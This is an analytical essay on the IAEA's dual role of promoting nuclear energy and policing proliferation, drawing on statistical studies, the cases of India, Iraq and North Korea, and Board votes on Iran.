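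Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, challenged Fuhrmann's article in the journal that had published it. Kroenig and Fuhrmann both think that some foreign help spreads nuclear weapons, but they disagree about which kinds. This matters for the IAEA because its 1979 rules already require safeguards on most of the help that worries Kroenig. Fuhrmann also worries about training courses, which the rules exempt.

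According to Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, Philipp Bleek's statistical models supported neither Fuhrmann's finding nor Kroenig's, and in some of them countries that received civilian help were significantly less likely to get the bomb. Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect and suspected that he had left out some other factor. His suspicion is reasonable, but it also applies to the models in which help appears dangerous.

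### The Agency's own projects

Most of this research concerns deals between governments, but Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, their article in a journal issue introduced by Gartzke and Kroenig (2014), compared the projects that countries had received since 1972 with their decisions to seek nuclear weapons. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. Brown and Kaplow found the effect statistically significant and judged it large enough to matter in practice.

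This result is not evidence that the cancer, farming and water projects that now receive most of the programme's money encourage weapons work. The result also rests on even fewer cases than Miller's, because France, China, Israel and India, among others, had begun their weapons work before 1972, which leaves only about ten weapons programmes to explain.

Reverse causation is a particular problem here because governments choose which projects to request. A government considering a bomb would naturally ask for help with uranium, as North Korea did, rather than with controlling fruit flies. The help may have contributed almost nothing to the weapons programme. The finding would still be useful to the people who screen projects, because a request for help with the fuel cycle would be a warning sign whether the help caused the weapons programme or only preceded it. Screeners should then look at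 the government's other nuclear activities as well as whether the project's equipment is dangerous.

### One chance in 500, or one in 200

Miller's figures give the clearest comparison. They cover power reactors rather than assistance, but most countries with reactors have depended on foreign suppliers for the reactors or their fuel. The table gives his estimates of a country's yearly chance of starting a weapons programme, and the number of starts they imply.

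| Country's situation | Country-years, 1954–2000 | Programmes started | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor in operation | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor in operation | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor in operation or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor in operation or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely to start a weapons programme. The only one that did was Argentina, the doubtful case. But if reactors under construction also count, the yearly chance rises from about one in 500 to about one in 200. Over thirty years, the chance of starting a programme would rise from about 6% to 14%.

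The larger figure depends on very few countries. If reactors made no difference, about two of the 15 starts would have been in countries that had a reactor or were building one. The actual number was four. Miller calculates that a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten.

Countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrialised than most, which makes a weapons programme easier for them. Once Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting one were only about 1.4 times as high in countries with an energy programme. Applied to the 0.20% in the table, that gives a yearly chance of about 0.28%, or about 8% over thirty years. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of Miller's nine models, countries with energy programmes were less likely to start a weapons programme, and he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine.

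The statistical link between reactors and weapons programmes depends heavily on Iran. Iran began building the Bushehr reactors in 1975 and started its weapons programme during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when construction had stopped. Before any adjustment for wealth, countries with reactors finished or under construction had about 2.7 times the odds of starting a weapons programme. Without Iran, the figure falls to about 2.1 and is no longer close to statistically significant.

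Miller is right that these data do not show a large effect, but they cannot rule out a moderate one. He partly concedes this when he says that the tests have limited statistical power. If reactors doubled the risk, a study with four relevant cases could easily fail to detect it.

He also compared countries that already had weapons programmes. Four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme acquired nuclear weapons (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without one (China, Israel and North Korea). If North Korea is counted as having an energy programme, because an international consortium briefly began building power reactors there, the figures become five of ten and two of seven.

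### Why reactors might hold a government back

Miller accepts that having a reactor makes it technically easier to build a bomb. He argues that the link with weapons programmes is still weak because other governments watch a country with a nuclear industry more closely and can threaten to stop supplying it, which makes building a bomb politically harder.

For evidence of the attention, he used 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of assessments of countries with power reactors and 52% of those of countries without. But they overestimated it in 48% of assessments of countries with reactors and only 15% of the rest. That leaves 37% of assessments correct for countries with reactors and 33% for those without, so reactors made analysts more likely to overestimate a weapons programme but hardly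 more accurate.

Alarm about a country's nuclear programme can still restrain its government, because other countries respond with pressure. Between 1945 and 2000, countries seeking nuclear weapons were under US sanctions in 29% of the years when they had a nuclear energy programme and 9% of the years when they did not.

The threat seems to have worked best on countries that needed imported fuel. Sweden's planners had hoped to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of generating electricity. But by the early 1960s their reactors used American heavy water, and diverting them to military use would have broken the spirit of an agreement with Washington. The cheaper reactors that Sweden then preferred needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over the country's nuclear work, most said Taiwan had to accept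 them, because reactors would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

Miller admits that Sweden and Taiwan are easy cases for his argument, since both were friendly with the United States and Taiwan also depended on it for protection. The leverage is also weaker now that American companies no longer dominate the reactor trade. He cites research suggesting that competition between suppliers lowers the standards they demand of customers, as John Hall feared when he decided in the 1950s that the United States should stay in the business.

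His argument is less reassuring about the help that the IAEA itself gives. A country that buys a power reactor needs fuel and parts for decades, so its suppliers can keep making demands. A government that sends twenty engineers on training courses gains their knowledge and needs nothing further from the Agency. If dependence restrains governments, small technical projects do little to restrain them. The main limit on the danger of these projects is their subject matter.

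Refusing to sell a country reactors would not stop it from seeking a bomb by other means. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly acquired enrichment technology. In 1983 the CIA still thought an Iraqi weapon would depend on a foreign supplier soon providing a large reactor, preferably a power reactor. Iraq was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its programme.

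### The scientists who left Yugoslavia

Hymans goes further than Miller and argues that foreign help can make a weapons programme technically weaker. Engineers learn much of their work by doing it, and suppliers often can't or won't pass on that experience, so recipients often gain less than many writers on proliferation assume. Alexander Montgomery, who studies nuclear assistance, has made the same point, and his statistical results were similar to Bleek's.

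Hymans also borrows an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that people unhappy with an organisation can leave it, complain or stay loyal. A secret bomb project needs its best scientists to stay loyal for years. Scientists who have trained abroad have foreign colleagues and job offers, so they can leave, and being able to leave makes them more confident about complaining.

Hymans studied Yugoslavia under Tito to test whether civilian nuclear help makes weapons programmes more likely. The United States, the Soviet Union and European states gave the country generous help in the 1950s and 1960s and imposed few controls. These conditions should have made it easier for peaceful help to produce a bomb, but according to Hymans, many Yugoslav scientists left or resisted the government's plans, and their international ties hastened the programme's collapse.

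Yugoslavia is only one case, and it let its citizens travel and work abroad more freely than other communist states did. A government that can stop its scientists from leaving would lose fewer of them. The help Yugoslavia received also had some military value. According to *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, the country had reactors and a small reprocessing plant working at its institute near Belgrade by 1966. In 1977 one of its generals, Ivan Kukoč, publicly advertised the country's industrial and technological capacity to meet its army's needs.

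Statistical studies can miss that kind of outcome. Miller's data classify Yugoslavia as having explored nuclear weapons but never seriously pursued them, so it counts as a country that had nuclear energy without a weapons programme. Yet civilian help had given it some of the means to make bomb material, and a neighbour planning an attack might have considered that.

### India's bomb

India offers the most direct evidence that peaceful help can lead to a weapon. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not require inspections. CIRUS ran on natural uranium and made plutonium well suited to weapons. India built its own reprocessing plant beside the reactor to extract the plutonium, using a method that American scientists had published.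 On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with that plutonium. The government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

India, one of Fuhrmann's two main cases, fits his argument well. Foreigners had provided the reactor and trained many of the scientists. The expert Joseph Cirincione said of the Indian bomb, "We basically gave it to them." India had also lost a war to China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so India faced the kind of security threat that Fuhrmann argues makes civilian help most dangerous.

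That is too simple, since Indian engineers built the reprocessing plant and the device. India had wanted a strong nuclear industry since the 1940s and might well have built its own reactor, though probably later. Its scientists also behaved differently from the Yugoslavs Hymans describes. Homi Bhabha studied at Cambridge and Raja Ramanna, who led the work on the 1974 device, took his doctorate in London, and both returned to India.

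Miller sees India as showing the limits of political restraint. American analysts generally judged India's programme correctly or overestimated it, but that did not stop it. Miller's statistics also leave out the most important part of the case, the CIRUS research reactor, because he excludes such reactors to isolate the effect of power stations. India appears in his data only because of the power reactors it began building in the 1960s. Anyone deciding whether to help another country with a research reactor should therefore give the Indian case more weight than his averages.

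The case is weaker evidence against help given through the IAEA. CIRUS came from a deal between governments that Canada agreed to before the Agency existed. If India had obtained the reactor through the Agency, the Statute would have placed its fuel and plutonium under safeguards. Bhabha understood this and tried in 1956 to keep natural uranium free from inspection. Inspectors might well have stopped India from using the plutonium, or at least exposed the use early, but they could not have done anything about what its scientists had learned abroad.

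Governments tightened their rules after the test. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the group adopted the same condition in 1992. The lessons of the 1950s may therefore not apply to later assistance, because a buyer in India's position would now face inspections that India did not.

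But the United States also made an exception for India itself. It waived its late-1970s sanctions to pursue other foreign policy goals. In 2006 Congress allowed the president to set aside several legal conditions on nuclear trade with India, and a cooperation agreement came into force on 6 December 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. By then India had tested more weapons and still had not joined the NPT. Miller's argument depends on governments fearing that they will lose nuclear trade if they build a bomb, and India had shown that a large and useful enough country could eventually have both the weapons and the trade.

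## Did promotion weaken the inspections?

Whether or not civilian help makes governments more likely to seek a bomb, critics of the IAEA say promoting nuclear energy makes the Agency worse at catching those that do. Promotion could take money that inspectors need, fill the Agency with people who like the nuclear industry and expect the best of it, or make officials reluctant to offend governments they are also trying to help. It could also produce inspection rules that put the convenience of civilian plants ahead of finding cheats. Iraq before 1991 is the best test of all four possibilities because it was the inspectors' worst failure.

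### What Roger Richter told the Senate

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building for Iraq at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors had found nothing wrong there. Nine days later Roger Richter, the only American in the IAEA section that covered Iraq, resigned. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981) reproduces his testimony to American senators on 19 June.

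Richter asked the senators to imagine inspecting Osirak. They would have to be Soviet or Hungarian, because a state could reject inspectors by nationality and Iraq had received no others since 1976. They would give several weeks' notice and apply for a visa. At the reactor they would compare the operator's list of fuel with the Agency's and test the fresh fuel with a meter. If the fuel was already in the reactor, they would count it through about 20 feet of water. To check that it was real, they could ask the operator to switch the reactor on and look for a blue glow.

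The inspectors could not enter the Italian-supplied laboratories next door, where Iraq could have separated plutonium, unless Iraq declared that they held nuclear material. They also could not ask what had become of 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that Iraq had imported from Portugal, because full safeguards did not apply to uranium in that form. Richter feared that Iraq would turn the yellowcake into metal, expose it in the reactor to make plutonium and remove it between inspections, which would take place only three times a year. He thought the reactor could make 17 to 24 kg of plutonium a year, and the Agency counts 8 kg as enough for one crude bomb.

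The American government replied in writing, after checking with the IAEA, that Osirak could not make that much plutonium without a steady supply of French fuel. It added that the Agency was planning extra measures for when the reactor started, perhaps including cameras. The Agency's agreement with Iraq allowed up to 50 inspector-days a year at each of the two French reactors, with some visits unannounced. Another witness, Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory, said the hidden uranium would give off up to a tenth of the reactor's heat, so Iraq would have needed extra cooling equipment, which inspectors would probably have noticed.

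These were good answers about Osirak, which Richter had not inspected himself. But he also complained that inspectors had no authority to look for anything a government had not declared. The American government defended that limit, considering it unreasonable for inspectors to "roam across a country looking for unreported nuclear materials".

### What inspectors found in 1991

After losing the reactor, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. The Agency's inspectors kept checking the fuel they knew about. In November 1981 they counted 39 French fuel assemblies containing about 12.5 kg of highly enriched uranium (HEU), and the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had broken its agreement. The inspectors returned about twice a year. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project, a research group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, told Congress that the Agency consistently rated Iraq's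 compliance "exemplary". He agreed that it had been exemplary at the places the Agency inspected (Milhollin, 1993, *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*).

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors again accounted for all the declared material. Hansard (1990) records that the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament of this result and, a week later, declined to seek a report on the inspection's reliability because the government had confidence in the Agency's procedures.

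After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered the Agency to find and remove any nuclear weapons work. In April 1991 Iraq declared only material that inspectors already knew about, according to the Federation of American Scientists. When the Agency's second team reached a military camp that summer, Iraqi guards refused to let it in at the front while a convoy tried to leave by the back. Inspectors photographed the trucks, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The IAEA concluded that Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnets, a method the United States had used at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War.

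The inspectors had not found this programme by their usual methods. Their recollections, published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, describe how an Oak Ridge veteran sorting American intelligence photographs in Vienna recognised the layout of an enrichment plant at Tarmiya. Two former UN inspectors cited by Milhollin estimated that when Iraq invaded Kuwait, it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for its first bomb.

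Iraq had also planned to use the uranium it had declared. It later admitted that it intended to divert all its HEU after the November 1990 inspection and enrich it further, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. About 26 kg of the HEU was fresh or only lightly irradiated, so relatively easy to handle. The bombing that began in January 1991 stopped the plan.

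Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, and Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center in Washington, have long warned about this weakness. The Agency assumes that a state could turn HEU or plutonium into a bomb in 7 to 10 days, according to *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts, 2012), a study that Sokolski's centre commissioned. Iraq could expect months between inspections. Gilinsky and Sokolski conclude that inspections of such material cannot give useful warning, and that governments should not treat building the plants that make it as an ordinary peaceful right. They are right about the timing, but the timing would be the same if the inspectors worked for a body that did no promotion.

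### The law was narrow, and practice was narrower

Routine inspectors could go only to declared places, so their legal mandate explains much of the failure in Iraq, but not all of it. In the early 1970s, when governments were negotiating the model safeguards agreement for NPT members, South Africa proposed limiting safeguards to declared material. The other governments rejected this because a state could cheat by leaving material out of its declaration. Trevor Findlay of the University of Melbourne describes this in *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (Pursuit, 2022). The Agency therefore had a duty to ensure that safeguards covered undeclared material too, and it could request a special inspection if it doubted what a state had told it.

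South Africa had failed to get some inspection practices forbidden, but Agency officials gradually stopped using them anyway. They came to see special inspections as too politically sensitive to request. They did not train inspectors to notice signs of hidden nuclear work, and they did not let inspectors consider press reports, including some about Iraqi nuclear smuggling.

John Carlson, who headed Australia's safeguards office for two decades, explains the habit in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Findlay's book on the subject. The workload was growing fast, the Agency lacked good techniques for finding secret sites, and its officials believed that governments would not accept anything resembling a police force. They also assumed that a secret programme would begin with material taken from a declared plant, where they would notice the loss, but Iraq extracted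 its own uranium from phosphate ore.

None of these reasons depends on wanting to sell reactors. The United States, which worried more than most about proliferation, defended the same approach in 1981. I think the inspections failed in Iraq mainly because routine access was limited and the Agency did not use the wider powers it had.

### Rules written to protect the industry

Some of those limits did come from a wish to protect civilian nuclear energy. Like the NPT, the model agreement requires safeguards to avoid hampering development, and it also requires the Agency to avoid "undue interference" in peaceful activities. It confines routine inspectors to strategic points and caps their time. The agreement defines an inspector-year as 300 days and allows a reactor at most a sixth of one, which gives the 50 days that applied at Osirak.

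Uranium-exporting states lobbied for the exemption that covered Iraq's yellowcake, according to *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, Davenport's (2022) review of Roehrlich's history. Some European governments had wanted to inspect themselves because they feared foreign inspectors would steal industrial secrets. Of the four ways promotion might harm policing, concessions to industry have the strongest evidence because they are in the text of the agreement.

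Governments, not the Agency's promotional staff, wrote the limits on inspections, and those with the largest nuclear industries had the most to protect. If the members moved the inspectors to a separate organisation, the same treaty and agreements would still bind them.

The Additional Protocol was the main attempt to loosen the limits on inspectors. After the discoveries in Iraq, the Agency first used powers it already had, such as asking states for more information about their nuclear work. In 1993 it began "93+2", a programme to decide what else it needed, which officials hoped to finish in two years. Some of the measures required new legal authority, so governments negotiated the protocol, finishing in 1997.

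The protocol closed the gaps Richter had described. A state that accepts it must report any large holding of yellowcake, and inspectors can enter the laboratories next to a declared reactor. Governments still kept some protection for industry, since a state may arrange an inspector's visit so as to hide commercial secrets.

The GAO reported in 2005 that stronger inspection methods had helped to reveal undeclared work in Iran, South Korea and Egypt. The IAEA's own Board had approved these methods even though the agency also promotes nuclear energy, which is evidence against the view that the dual mandate makes serious inspection impossible. However, about two thirds of NPT members had not brought the Additional Protocol into force by 2005. Roberts adds that if the budget does not grow, the Agency will make fewer ordinary inspections to fund the extra work.

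### Did promotion take the inspectors' money?

Inspections were underfunded. In 1981 the American government conceded that a lack of staff had kept them below the desirable level. Roberts found that between 1987 and 2010 the amount of nuclear material under safeguards, measured by how many bombs it could make, grew fivefold, while the number of inspection days stayed about the same. According to the GAO, the budget increase that began in 2004 was the first in 20 years to do more than cover inflation and salaries. It came to about $19 million, phased in over four years.

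Showing that promotion caused the shortage is much harder. The main contributors held down regular budgets across the UN system, and technical cooperation projects depend mostly on voluntary funding. The two budgets still affect each other through bargaining. In 1990 Tunisia's delegate asked the General Conference for "a proper balance" between promotional and regulatory work, according to the IAEA's record, and in 2003 higher targets for technical cooperation were part of the deal to increase the safeguards budget. In the 1990s the Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* took the opposite side and called for assurance that money for the Agency would not help a country like Iraq.

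More money would probably not have exposed Iraq's programme. Milhollin complained that the Agency spent most of its inspection funds in Germany, Japan and Canada, but it did so because those countries had a great deal of nuclear material to count. Under the old rules, a larger budget would have paid for more counting there. In Iraq, it might have paid for more visits to Tuwaitha, which could have made diverting the declared uranium riskier but would not have led inspectors to Tarmiya.

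### Were the inspectors too friendly to the industry?

Milhollin thought the Agency would always prefer to find nothing wrong, because catching a country making a bomb would mean admitting that the exports the Agency had helped to make respectable were too dangerous to sell. He added that the chief inspector in Iraq had earlier helped to sell the country equipment that it later misused, and that an Iraqi official who had once worked as an Agency inspector had helped to deceive later inspectors.

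The Agency's behaviour in 1981 fits this theory. Its Director General, Sigvard Eklund, told the Board that inspectors could have detected a diversion at Osirak, according to JTA's *Nuclear Expert Says International Inspection Agency Could Not Have Detected an Iraqi*. Davenport notes that the Agency even released confidential safeguards information to support its view that Iraq had kept its promises. But any inspectorate accused of incompetence would defend itself, even if it did not promote reactors.

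Richter, who had given up his job to criticise the system, called his colleagues "highly competent, motivated, and sincere" and blamed the narrow rights that governments had given them rather than bias. Findlay describes a culture of complacency, in which officials treated safeguards as a "gentleman's agreement" and inspection became a matter of ticking boxes. That is a serious fault, but it is one of routine bookkeeping rather than of promoting nuclear energy.

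Later evidence weakened one of Milhollin's examples. He attacked the chief inspector for saying in 1992 that Iraq's nuclear programme was "at zero". The inspector was not justified in claiming to have verified this so early, but American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that Saddam Hussein had ended the programme in 1991.

### Was the Agency afraid to offend the governments it helped?

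North Korea is the clearest evidence against the claim that promotion weakened the inspections. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, asked for a special inspection of two sites near Yongbyon, which American satellite photographs suggested might contain undeclared waste from making plutonium. He did so even though the Agency was helping North Korea look for uranium at the time. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board reported the country to the Security Council. Roberts, who is generally critical of the Agency's record, counts North Korea as the one prominent case in which its inspectors uncovered the violation themselves, though they needed American pictures.

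The Board has also ruled against Iran repeatedly while the Agency was helping with the Bushehr reactor or other projects. The evidence from Syria is less reassuring. The Board approved a power-plant study for Syria while its government was obstructing inspectors, and the Agency never demanded a special inspection, although American officials raised the possibility. The wish to treat a recipient of aid fairly influenced the decision on the study. The Agency's reluctance to demand an inspection could also have come from North Korea's earlier refusal, which had shown how little the Agency could do when a government said no.

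Member states can also be lenient towards countries that hardly need the Agency's help. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium as recently as 2000 without telling the Agency. The Board expressed "serious concern" but did not report South Korea to the Security Council. The country had a large nuclear industry and powerful allies, and it had come forward after accepting an Additional Protocol. Any of these might explain the Board's leniency better than South Korea's place in an aid programme.

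Assistance can also help the inspectors. When the Agency evaluates a state, it uses its own records, including those of technical cooperation, which show what equipment a laboratory has and which skills a government has asked for. If a country that has declared no uranium processing asks for help with it, inspectors have reason to ask why. The Agency keeps these evaluations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often the records have helped.

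### A summit and a health agreement

In March 2024 the Agency and the Belgian government held what they called the first Nuclear Energy Summit, in Brussels. Linda Pentz Gunter, who directs the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, attacked it in the CounterPunch article *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power*. She argued that civilian nuclear energy gives countries the materials, knowledge and people to make weapons. She also found it perverse for Grossi to warn of catastrophe at Ukraine's Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant while urging other countries to build more reactors.

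Her complaint is mainly about nuclear power. Separating the inspectors from the promoters would not resolve it, since a purely promotional agency could hold the same summit. But she has a point about Grossi's position. He reports on whether governments are hiding nuclear work and also asks them to invest in nuclear power, so an inspected government could reasonably wonder which job he is doing when he visits.

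Other campaigners object to a 1959 agreement between the IAEA and the World Health Organization (WHO). It requires either body, when planning work in which the other may have a substantial interest, to consult the other and try to settle the matter by mutual agreement. Critics say this gives the IAEA a veto over research into the harm radiation does, and they suspect it led the WHO to play down the death toll from Chernobyl.

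The WHO replies that the agreement does not subordinate it to the IAEA or affect its independence, and that the text protects its right to do health research. Its record partly supports this. In 2005 a group that included both organisations estimated that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to Chernobyl's radiation might eventually die from it. The next year the WHO's cancer research agency published an estimate of about 16,000 deaths across Europe. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different populations, but the IAEA would probably have blocked the larger one if it had a veto. A duty to consult could still discourage people from proposing a study, which would leave no trace. In any case, the agreement concerns health research and has no bearing on safeguards.

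### The American split of 1974

Critics of the dual mandate often point to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both developed nuclear power and licensed the companies that used it. By the early 1970s its own safety experts were complaining that it dismissed their doubts about reactors. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave the development work to an agency that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Milhollin told Congress that the change had made American regulation far more credible and that the UN should copy it.

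The American experience is more mixed. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new regulator, which had inherited much of its staff from its predecessor. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, which shows that a legislature can bring promotion back without merging the regulator with a promotional agency.

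The American regulator also has powers that no international inspectorate has. It can refuse a licence, fine a company or shut its reactor, and the company cannot reject an inspector because of his nationality. The IAEA's inspectors work under agreements that the inspected governments negotiated. Those governments also pay for the Agency, take turns on its Board and can leave the NPT at three months' notice. Tariq Rauf, who ran the Agency's work on the fuel bank, said in Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, that its members fund and govern it and that the stronger ones use their influence. Splitting the Agency would remove one possible reason for leniency but leave these limits and pressures in place.

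Roberts suggests a smaller change: having the safeguards and promotional sides report separately to the Board and the Director General. This would have been useful in November 2008, when the Board had to decide on Syria's study. It would cost little and would not require amending the Statute.

Milhollin wanted to go further. He proposed that a new body, answering to the Security Council, search for hidden sites while the IAEA kept checking declared ones. He compared relying on the Board, on which countries such as Iraq, Libya and Syria had served, to letting "a committee of arsonists decide where to send the fire truck". His model was the UN Special Commission, which was then destroying Iraq's chemical weapons and missiles. It had broad powers because Iraq had just lost a war and the Council's permanent members agreed on what to do. It lasted only until 1998, when Iraq stopped cooperating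 and those members no longer agreed. Unlike the Council, the Board has no vetoes, so Russia and China could not stop it from reporting Iran in September 2026.

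## Did assistance buy developing states' support for safeguards?

The main defence of the dual mandate is political. Its defenders say that, whatever effect promotion had on the inspectors, most developing states would not have let them in without the promotional work. They say these states would have stayed out of the NPT, voted against inspections or refused to help pay for them, and blocked attempts to strengthen them. This is a stronger claim than the undisputed one that developing states value assistance and ask for more of it.

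If the defenders are right, states should have joined when joining brought assistance, and should give that as their reason. Governments that received more help should have been more willing to vote for enforcement, and states should have accepted stronger inspections more readily as assistance grew. Assistance must also have won support that states would not have given anyway. A country that doesn't want a bomb but worries that its neighbour might build one benefits from the NPT even if it receives no assistance.

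### What developing states won in 1968

The best evidence for the claim comes from the negotiating record of the NPT. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts. Article IV then protected the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to an exchange of information, but did not require any state to help another. Mexico proposed requiring states to cooperate if they were able to, and the draft of January 1968 included a duty to cooperate.

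The superpowers still needed votes in the UN General Assembly that spring. At the end of May they extended the exchange to equipment and materials, made all parties "undertake to facilitate" it, and added a reference to the needs of developing areas. On 12 June the Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

The Americans and Soviets evidently thought these changes would win support, and they probably did win some. The changes committed them to little, since Article IV sets no amounts or dates. But the changes failed to persuade the developing states with the largest nuclear plans. India, Brazil and Argentina all abstained. India, which had fought the safeguards in the Agency's Statute in 1956, never joined the treaty. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after they had ended their nuclear rivalry and begun inspecting each other's plants.

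### Joining the treaty and joining the Agency

IAEA members can receive technical cooperation whether or not they have joined the NPT, so governments had no reason to sign the treaty to get it. Argentina and Brazil received it for decades outside the treaty, Cuba did until it joined in 2002, and Pakistan still does.

Article IV offered easier access to nuclear trade, which the Agency's projects did not. Since 1992 the main exporters have refused to sell reactors to states, other than India, that lack safeguards on all their nuclear activities. This gave states a real reason to join the treaty, but only if they could afford a reactor, and few developing countries could.

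Assistance has been better at attracting members to the IAEA than at winning support for safeguards. The Vienna Group of Ten, mostly European governments that write joint papers for NPT meetings, counted 146 IAEA members that had taken part in technical cooperation, 35 of them among the least developed countries. Many of the Agency's recent members are small states with no nuclear industry, and the technical cooperation projects are the obvious attraction.

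Most of these states, however, had accepted safeguards long before they joined the IAEA. Samoa joined the NPT in 1975, brought its safeguards agreement into force in 1979 and joined the IAEA only in 2021. In 2024 more than a dozen NPT parties still did not belong to the Agency, although the treaty requires them to accept the Agency's inspectors.

Assistance also did not persuade poor countries to pay much for the inspections. From the 1970s, special rules protected low-income members from most of the rising cost of safeguards, and rich members made up the difference. Developing states had more influence through their votes on the budget, and in 2003 Western governments secured a larger safeguards budget partly by agreeing to higher targets for technical cooperation. This is the clearest case on record of assistance being exchanged for support for safeguards, but the deal only funded inspections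 and did not secure any state's consent to be inspected.

Governments describe the bargain differently depending on which side of it they are on. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), on behalf of the movement's members that are party to the NPT, calls cooperation on peaceful uses of nuclear energy an integral part of the "grand bargain" on which the treaty's near-universal support rests. Those members were asking for more assistance at the time, so they had good reason to describe their support as conditional on it.

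Ford (2018), in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*, a speech he gave in Vienna as US Assistant Secretary of State, described the relationship the other way round. He told a ministerial meeting that safeguards make it safe to share nuclear technology, so countries that receive help should be grateful for safeguards. He said the United States had given more than $374 million in extrabudgetary contributions since 2010 to promote peaceful uses through the IAEA. From 2011 to 2017 it supplied nearly a third of the extrabudgetary money for technical cooperation, more than the next eleven donors together.

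Both accounts could be true, since inspections can make donors willing to give aid and aid can make recipients willing to accept inspections. But the successes Ford credited to the non-proliferation regime included a food-testing laboratory in Pakistan and a fruit-fly campaign involving Israel, two nuclear-armed states that received these benefits without joining the NPT.

### Pressure from the superpowers

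Some governments joined the NPT because stronger ones insisted. South Korea ratified it in April 1975 under American and Canadian pressure, while it was trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that such pressure was essential to the treaty, but that the pressure could work only if most states didn't need it.

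The argument starts from the limits of coercion. Suppose a superpower has to go through a serious crisis, with sanctions and perhaps a damaged alliance, to force one determined government to give up its weapons plans. It can manage five such crises but not fifty, so the treaty has to be attractive enough for the great majority of states to comply voluntarily. Those states also need to know that someone will deal with the five holdouts, because a state that gives up the bomb while its rival builds one is worse off than before. In the Cold War the superpowers had to act together, because if only one of them had disciplined its allies, the other could have exploited the resentment.

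Coe and Vaynman find signs of this cooperation in the negotiation and enforcement of the NPT, and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or comply. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks they neglect the wider Cold War. He gives more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany, and to the two powers' need to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other.

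Either version weakens the claim about assistance but doesn't refute it. Pressure explains support from the states that worried the superpowers, but most developing countries were not among them. Coe and Vaynman's explanation still depends on the other states willingly accepting a bargain, and technical assistance might have helped make it acceptable.

Assistance may not have been the main reason developing states supported safeguards. Kaplow (2014) describes the core of many international agreements as an exchange of restraint, in which states forgo something because others forgo it too. Members then watch the agreement's record to judge whether the others will comply. If most developing states joined the NPT for that reason, successful inspections are themselves the benefit, and each case of cheating that inspectors miss does more harm than a cut in aid.

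Few studies measure how the Agency's aid affected governments' support for inspections. In the closest, Brown and Kaplow examine whether recipients went on to seek weapons. Their result for fuel-cycle projects casts doubt on the idea that aid secured good behaviour, but it does not explain why states joined the treaty.

### The votes on Iran in 2005 and 2006

Two votes on Iran in the IAEA's Board of Governors offer a more direct test, because governments had to take a public position on enforcement and the auditors' figures show how much assistance some of them were getting. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. On 4 February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

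| State | September 2005 | February 2006 | Assistance received |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | for | for | $3.4 million, 1997–2007 |
| Pakistan | abstained | not on the Board | $17.3 million, 1997–2007 |
| Syria | not on the Board | against | $14.5 million, 1997–2007 |
| Cuba | not on the Board | against | $13.7 million, 1997–2007 |
| Argentina | for | for | about $1.5 million in 2007 |
| Brazil | abstained | for | about $1.5 million in 2007 |

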